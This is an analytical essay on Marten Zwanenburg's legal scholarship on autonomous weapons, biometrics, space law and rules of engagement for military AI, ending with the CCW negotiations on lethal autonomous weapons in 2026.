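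Some face-recognition systems also keep learning while in use, which undermines the idea that criteria are settled in advance. This presumably complicates a weapons review, because the system in the field may no longer be the one the reviewer examined.

The hope that people and machines will correct each other's errors now looks weaker. Zwanenburg describes automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output even when other sources contradict it. The crew of the Vincennes showed much the same tendency with far simpler equipment. Trained systems also make errors with high confidence, and an enemy can cause these errors on purpose. A hat or glasses with the right pattern can mislead a face-recognition system, and someone with access to the training data can plant a weakness to exploit later. The 2005 paper does not consider an opponent who tries to fool the agent.

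Limiting the conditions of use is a partial answer. Zwanenburg takes an example from Daragh Murray, who writes on human rights law. In it, an assessment before deployment might find the risk of false matches acceptable by day but unacceptable at night. Such a limit is still a general rule, but it is set for a particular operation by someone who knows things the original designer did not. It will not deal with the hijacked airliner, where the sensors could be working perfectly and the difficulty lay in what the aircraft was about to do.

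Parts of the 2005 paper are now dated. Combatants must distinguish themselves from civilians, at least by carrying their weapons openly, and a program cannot do that. The paper therefore discusses keeping military software agents on computers with designated military Internet addresses, and raises concerns about agents that move between computers. A related problem is still relevant. On a broad reading of direct participation in hostilities, a civilian technician could lose protection from attack merely by maintaining the computers that a commander's communications depend on.

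### Through space and biometrics

Zwanenburg did not specialize in autonomous weapons after this paper. The University of Amsterdam's *Marten Zwanenburg named professor of Military Law* (2021) listed his research topics at the time as military operations in space, biometrics and human rights law abroad. The Lieber Institute's *Prof Marten Zwanenburg*, a profile from the law-of-war institute at West Point, also mentions biometrics and space but not autonomous weapons. He returned to autonomous weapons as one case of the wider question of how to apply old treaties to equipment their drafters had never seen.

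*Et inter astra vigent leges* (Zwanenburg, 2021), an article on space, illustrates the method by looking for places where the space treaties and IHL conflict or leave gaps. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for instance, prohibits nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but no treaty prohibits conventional weapons there. The title, which means that laws are in force among the stars too, adapts the motto of the Dutch military legal service. Zwanenburg wrote the article in a personal capacity while still at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, drawing on a longer article with Jeroen van den Boogaard.

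Military astronauts are the best example of a conflict between space law and IHL. If they make an emergency landing in another state, the treaty on the rescue of astronauts requires that state to return them. If the two states are at war, IHL would allow it to take them prisoner. Zwanenburg notes that the more specific rule normally prevails, but does not say which rule is more specific. He also asks in the article whether a contract between an army and the owner of a civilian satellite is enough to make the satellite a lawful target. This question is close to the problem of shared civilian and military networks in the 2005 paper.

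The article ends with advice to the Netherlands, which was about to have its first military satellite launched. Experts were drafting manuals on the law of military operations in space, and the article argues that a country with military ambitions there should take part in the discussion, because experience suggests that such manuals influence how states later read the rules. In University of Amsterdam (2022), an interview before the inaugural lecture that December, Zwanenburg named space technology, AI and biometrics as the lecture's three subjects and said the work would focus mainly on interpreting existing law.

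Zwanenburg's work on biometrics deals more directly with weapons. *Know Thy Enemy* (Zwanenburg, 2021) begins with an American patrol in the Afghan village of Sarenzai in 2012. The soldiers stopped a man they did not recognise and scanned his fingerprints with a device that identified him as the second most wanted Taliban member in southern Afghanistan. Zwanenburg argues that such a device is not a weapon or a means or method of warfare, because it cannot injure anyone and only supports attacks by other means. A state therefore need not put it through a weapons review, although it must review a new weapon with biometrics built in. He mentions reports of Turkish drones that use face recognition to find human targets and can launch missiles autonomously.

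The article also points out that biometrics can establish who a person is, but not whether the law allows an attack on that person. Even a drone that recognised every face correctly would need other information showing that the man was, say, the commander of an armed group. Biometrics can identify him only if someone has already recorded his features, and the features that a sensor can read from far away, such as face and gait, are relatively poor at telling people apart. If enough doubt remains, the attacker must treat him as a civilian.

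By 2021, Zwanenburg had extended the 2005 argument that better technology makes mistakes harder to excuse. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and he reads this as including a reasonable effort to find information they do not yet have. An armed force that can identify people from a distance may therefore have to use that ability, depending on the circumstances. This is persuasive when the equipment is reliable, but a commander using a trained system in unfamiliar conditions may find it hard to tell whether the extra information is an improvement.

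Much of Zwanenburg's work on biometrics is about privacy and prisoners. In a chapter, *The use of biometrics in military operations abroad*, Zwanenburg and van de Put apply the European Convention on Human Rights to armed forces outside their own territory. In a blog post, *Biometrics and International Humanitarian Law*, Zwanenburg (2021) starts from reports that the Taliban had obtained American biometric devices that August. He has also helped to develop the field. In a call for papers, ISMLLW (2023), the military-law society behind the Leuven Manual, asked for proposals to be sent to Zwanenburg, and conferences followed in Tallinn in 2024 and 2025.

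From 2024 onwards, more of the University of Amsterdam's list concerns military AI. Zwanenburg lectured on AI in armed conflict in Leiden that March, and in November he took part in a workshop in The Hague on rules of engagement for military AI. A year later he gave a talk at West Point on states that share data to train and test such systems. According to the 2026 article, a machine may act on a biometric match without a person in between, as when an autonomous weapon system contains the biometrics.

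### A role in Dutch policy?

Zwanenburg moved to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs in 2014, the year states held their first talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. The public record does not show that Zwanenburg worked on the Dutch position in those talks.

The 2015 report by the AIV and CAVV lists the committee that prepared it, the liaison officers from the two ministries, and the experts the committee consulted. Gill sat on the committee, but Zwanenburg is not in any of these groups. The government asked for an update in June 2020, and the English version appeared in April 2022. Its appendix of experts includes Paul Ducheine from the Defence Academy, Max van Rij from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Hans Boddens Hosang from the Ministry of Defence. Boddens Hosang was one of the two ministry lawyers who wrote the 2005 paper,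 and the other is not listed.

Diplomats have publicly represented Dutch policy at the CCW. Reint Vogelaar, of the Dutch mission in Geneva, delivered a statement on the challenges that these weapons pose to IHL (Netherlands, 2019). Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, was chairing the talks in early 2026, according to *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026). These facts don't show which lawyers helped behind the scenes. Zwanenburg's job title is not evidence that he took part, but the absence of his name is only weak evidence that he didn't, because ministry lawyers often leave no public trace.

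Zwanenburg's contribution to other defence questions is public. In the University of Amsterdam's *Defense needs to show their teeth* (2025), a colleague describes "Teeth for the Lion", a report they wrote with Zwanenburg and Peter Pijpers about what the Netherlands needs to deter its enemies. The Minister of Defence sent the report to parliament.

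## What does Zwanenburg say about regulating military AI and autonomous weapons?

In an interview with the University of Amsterdam before giving an inaugural lecture there on 14 December 2022, Zwanenburg described three ways to clarify the law on new military technology. States can interpret existing law to cover the technology, make new rules, or agree on non-binding guidelines, which sometimes become rules later. Zwanenburg's own work would be mainly on interpretation.

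The choice seems partly practical. New rules need agreement between states, and Zwanenburg thought it would be hard even to get the United States and Russia to the same table. Interpretation has a milder form of the same problem, since a reading of a treaty settles little until other states accept it, but a scholar can start on it without waiting for a conference. Zwanenburg also thought that leaving the law unclear prevents armed forces that want to comply from planning properly, and lets "malicious powers" exploit the uncertainty.

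Zwanenburg said in the same interview that blinding lasers, which states banned in a 1995 protocol to the CCW, are the only military technology to have been banned in advance. That claim is too strong, because there are earlier examples. At The Hague in 1899, a group of states promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas, which no modern army had yet fired in battle. The Outer Space Treaty, which Zwanenburg had written about a year before the lecture, banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any state had stationed them there.

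The gas declaration does support another of Zwanenburg's remarks, that states can regulate a technology properly only once they understand it. The declaration covered only projectiles, and Germany's first large gas attack, at Ypres in 1915, used chlorine released from cylinders. Zwanenburg explains the laser ban by saying that the weapon was seen as unnecessary for military purposes, although the Americans were far along in developing it. Few general staffs would consider AI militarily unnecessary.

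### Missiles, deleted data and AI

Zwanenburg wrote *The 'Technology War' and International Law* (2024) with Steven van de Put, a legal adviser in the Dutch air force who teaches at the Defence Academy. Using examples from Ukraine, they sort new military technologies into those that fit existing rules as they stand, those that fit once states have interpreted the rules, and those that may need new rules.

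Existing rules cover hypersonic missiles. Russia has reportedly used the Kinzhal, an air-launched missile that flies at more than five times the speed of sound and is very hard to intercept. An attacker who fires one must still choose a military objective and weigh the expected civilian harm, as with a slower missile. The speed matters more for self-defence. Many states accept that a state may respond to an imminent attack, and a faster missile may make the threatened state feel compelled to act earlier. The authors think this changes how the law applies to the facts without changing what the law means.

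Applying the law of war to cyber operations on data requires interpretation. In January 2023 hackers, allegedly a unit of Russian military intelligence, used the program CaddyWiper to delete data from the systems of the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform. A lawyer has to answer two questions before calling this a breach of the principle of distinction. The first is whether data is an "object", a word lawyers have traditionally used for tangible things. Denmark and Israel say that it is not, while Germany and Norway say that at least some data is. The second is whether deleting files without physical damage is an "attack", which Additional Protocol I defines as an act of violence. If the answer to either question is no, the rule against attacking civilian objects does not protect the agency's files.

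AI-enabled weapons are the chapter's main example of a technology that may need new rules. Van de Put and Zwanenburg place them in this group because states and others are calling for such rules, and they say explicitly that no innate characteristic of the technology determines the classification. They offer a way to classify the problem but do not recommend a treaty, leaving governments to decide what to do.

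This is an odd test for a legal classification, because it measures demand for new rules. Thermobaric weapons, which some civil society groups want banned, come under the same heading, although states have shown little interest in banning them. Cyber operations partly meet the test, since Microsoft and others have campaigned for a "Digital Geneva Convention". The authors acknowledge that the categories overlap. Their conclusion describes the group slightly differently, as technologies that existing law may not adequately address even when interpreted. A campaign for a treaty does not prove that the law is inadequate. AI weapons fit the first description, but whether they fit the second is disputed, because the governments that oppose a treaty say that existing law is enough.

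### Regulating early or late

If a technology does need new rules, states must decide when to write them. Van de Put and Zwanenburg set out two approaches without choosing between them. One is to wait until states understand what the technology does, because rules written too early may be bad and may hold back something useful. The other, the precautionary approach, is to act early for fear that waiting produces "too little too late". Some damage is irreparable, and a state that has spent money on a weapon will be less willing to give it up. The authors cite the view that precaution favours a ban if the risks are great enough.

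The argument about investment seems the strongest of these, because it means that waiting has a drawback even if nothing goes wrong. A state that delays negotiations to learn more will know more when they begin, but its arms industry will also know more and will by then have orders to protect.

Using a weapon in war can make it harder or easier to regulate. If it works well, states have a reason to resist limits, and the authors suggest this may partly explain why others see Russia as frustrating the CCW talks. But use also makes the risks visible and better understood, which weakens the argument that states need more time to study them. The chapter does not say which effect is likely to be stronger. Its one specific example of military AI in Ukraine doesn't help much, because it concerns a company that adapted its transcription service to process intercepted Russian communications. This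 service is very different from a weapon that picks its own targets, and nobody at the CCW is trying to ban it.

### Telling soldiers what a system may do

Armed forces can regulate their own use of AI without waiting for a treaty. They already control force through rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when, where and how they may use it. NATO and the EU keep collections of sample rules, which drafters adapt to each operation by filling in blanks. Other directives add detail. Boddens Hosang, Zwanenburg's co-author from 2005, gives the example of an order allowing artillery to fire at distant targets only if a forward observer can see them. The law does not require this, but a commander may want it to reduce civilian harm.

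In November 2024 two research projects, DILEMA and ELSA Lab Defence, held a workshop at the Asser Institute in The Hague, where lawyers, soldiers and technical experts discussed whether rules of engagement and military directives could control military AI. Zwanenburg had sat on the organising committee of DILEMA's 2023 conference, according to the Asser Institute (2023). He wrote up the workshop with Jonathan Kwik, Took and Aarts in the Asser Institute's *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence Harnessing Rules of Engagement and Military Directives* (2025).

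The participants considered whether the traditional numbered rules could include instructions specific to AI, and how the people who draft orders could turn technical detail into something a soldier can follow. They also worked on a fictional case, where they faced the difficulties of drafting such orders themselves. They agreed that rules of engagement remain the foundation, but thought that AI is so complex and unpredictable that it may also need flexible directives written for a particular system and context. The brief recommends that drafters prioritise such directives and build them from whichever military instruments suit the purpose. The Asser Institute's *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?* adds that effective control requires thorough risk assessments, clear instructions and continued training of operators.

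A numbered rule gives too little guidance for using a trained AI system. If a rule authorises attacks on enemy armoured vehicles, a gunner who can see the vehicle needs little more. An operator whose software proposes the targets also needs to know whether anyone has tested the software in snow, what confidence score it must give before the operator may rely on it, and whether last week's update changed any of this. Rules of engagement normally regulate a weapon's effects and leave its operation to manuals and training. With a trained system, effects and operation are hard to separate because the system's error rate depends on the conditions of use.

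Boddens Hosang made a similar point in 2021, in a chapter written in a personal capacity while he was deputy director of legal affairs at the Ministry of Defence. He argued that the classic rules of engagement could work for autonomous weapons and cyber operations, but that armed forces might eventually have to move from rules addressed to operators towards rules for specific weapons. He would adapt the rules themselves, whereas the 2025 brief puts much of the detail into accompanying directives. Directives are presumably easier to keep current, since software changes quickly and rules of engagement often need political approval. The Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* makes a more confident claim than either, calling such rules "a well-suited tool" for regulating military AI.

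A directive of this kind can take effect long before a treaty, and it applies to the person using the system. Its weakness is that a state writes it for itself. Armed forces usually keep their rules of engagement secret, so an outsider would struggle to learn whether a directive on AI existed, let alone whether anyone had followed it. That should trouble Zwanenburg, whose doctoral work was about making armed forces accountable to the people they harm. A directive also does nothing to restrain an adversary who sees no need for such limits.

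The quality of a directive also depends on how well its drafter understands the system, which is harder to learn about if another state supplied the training data. In November 2025, Zwanenburg spoke about the legal challenges of sharing such data at a West Point workshop on AI in multinational operations. Zwanenburg had also co-written a 2022 conference paper on military data sharing in the European Union.

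The University of Amsterdam also lists a 2026 book, *A Research Agenda for Military Law*, which Zwanenburg edited with Ducheine, Gill and Pijpers. The four also wrote its short closing chapter on the way ahead for legal research. Zwanenburg's 2026 article on biometrics stays close to the programme of the inaugural lecture, since he thinks AI mostly amplifies old legal problems and so looks first to existing law.

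### The Dutch call for a ban

The Dutch government's official advisory bodies, the AIV and CAVV, have gone further than Zwanenburg on new rules. When they updated their 2015 report ahead of a CCW conference in December 2021, the most important change was an emphatic call for the government to support a ban on fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and engage targets without any human involvement. They argued that no state can use such weapons lawfully because the weapons cannot apply distinction, proportionality or the duty to take precautions.

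The two bodies called the rest semi-autonomous and wanted both regulation of these weapons and investment in them. They wrote that the Netherlands needed them for its security, but only under meaningful human control. By this they mainly meant that the person who decides to use the weapon must understand the information being processed and the place where the weapon will operate well enough to make an informed decision about whether the attack is lawful. Control also has to begin well before the attack, with the design and purchase of the weapon, because a commander cannot make up at the last moment for a display that doesn't show what the system is doing.

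The proposed ban does not fit neatly into one of Zwanenburg's three routes, because the advisers derived it by interpreting existing law and then asked for a new protocol to the CCW that would state it explicitly. The protocol would create little new law for states that already agreed with them. Its value would be in removing doubt, but states that reject the interpretation are also the least likely to sign.

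In June 2022 the ministers of foreign affairs and defence, Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), told parliament that the government adopted the recommendation for a ban in full. They acknowledged that the ban would be hard to draft. A broad definition could outlaw systems the Netherlands regards as vital, such as the Patriot air defence system and the Goalkeeper, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, while a narrow one could ban weapons that nobody has. The ministers also wanted the armed forces to remain free to study fully autonomous weapons that an enemy might use.

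They declined to adopt a definition of meaningful human control, because the control required depends on the situation. Shooting down a missile over the open sea requires less control than fighting in a crowded city. But they accepted the advisers' criteria as a good basis for regulation, including the type of target, how long the weapon is active and the area it covers. This approach is sensible as military advice, and it resembles the context-specific directives that the workshop in The Hague later favoured. It is more awkward as a basis for a treaty, because other states would find it hard to hold anyone to a standard that varies with every operation.

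The ministers divided the states in the CCW talks into four groups. One thought existing law was adequate. Another, which had long included the Netherlands, wanted to clarify the law without committing to a ban or new obligations. A third wanted to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others, and the last wanted a much wider ban. This division shows that the three categories in the 2024 chapter depend little on the weapon itself, since governments place the same technology in all three.

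Zwanenburg has not clearly joined any of these groups. In the interview, he leaves room for "perhaps new rules", and the 2024 chapter discusses AI weapons without endorsing a ban or using the phrase "meaningful human control". The 2005 paper did not propose a ban either. There is a case for this reticence, because a rule commanders can apply now may protect more people than a treaty the main military powers refuse to join. But the advisers' report is more helpful to states deciding whether to negotiate.

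### Geneva in late 2026

The government chose to keep working through the CCW because the states that matter most take part in it, although its decisions need consensus. In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to draw up elements of an "instrument", leaving open whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and from 2024 led work on a draft known as the rolling text. By 4 September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations based on it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

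The expert group reached consensus the following night. An AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), said the text defined lethal autonomous weapons. The Dutch ministers had said in 2022 that states could not agree on a definition. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called the text an important step that the Netherlands had helped to shape as chair. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) pointed out that the text was not binding. Campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it.

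The full membership met in November to decide what to do next. On 18 November, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act at once to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that 98 governments favoured binding rules. But all 128 parties had to agree, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those that resisted, according to Nieuws.nl's *Landen gaan werken aan regels voor autonome wapens* (2026).

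On 21 November the parties agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument, again without settling whether it will be binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, cited both a news report of a minimal consensus and a Swiss government statement welcoming "a significant step forward". Both descriptions are fair, because the parties have moved from listing elements to drafting but may still end up with only a political declaration. In 2022 Zwanenburg placed non-binding agreements of this kind between interpretation and new law.

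Zwanenburg's doubts about the United States and Russia look about half right. Both took part in the expert group's last session and were among its most frequent speakers, but neither would accept a mandate for a binding treaty. The two effects of battlefield use that the 2024 chapter describes also appeared. Armed forces were already using autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and campaigners argued that delay was putting civilians in danger, but countries that have the technology still opposed a binding ban. Their reluctance is older than some of these wars, so battlefield success cannot fully explain it. Under a consensus rule, a few reluctant states can block agreement.

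According to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), the conference chair, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said that states must now work out which weapons IHL would allow them to ban and which they should regulate. The Dutch advisers had proposed much the same division five years earlier. Drafters will have to word the ban so that it permits the Goalkeeper but still covers weapons that someone might want to build.
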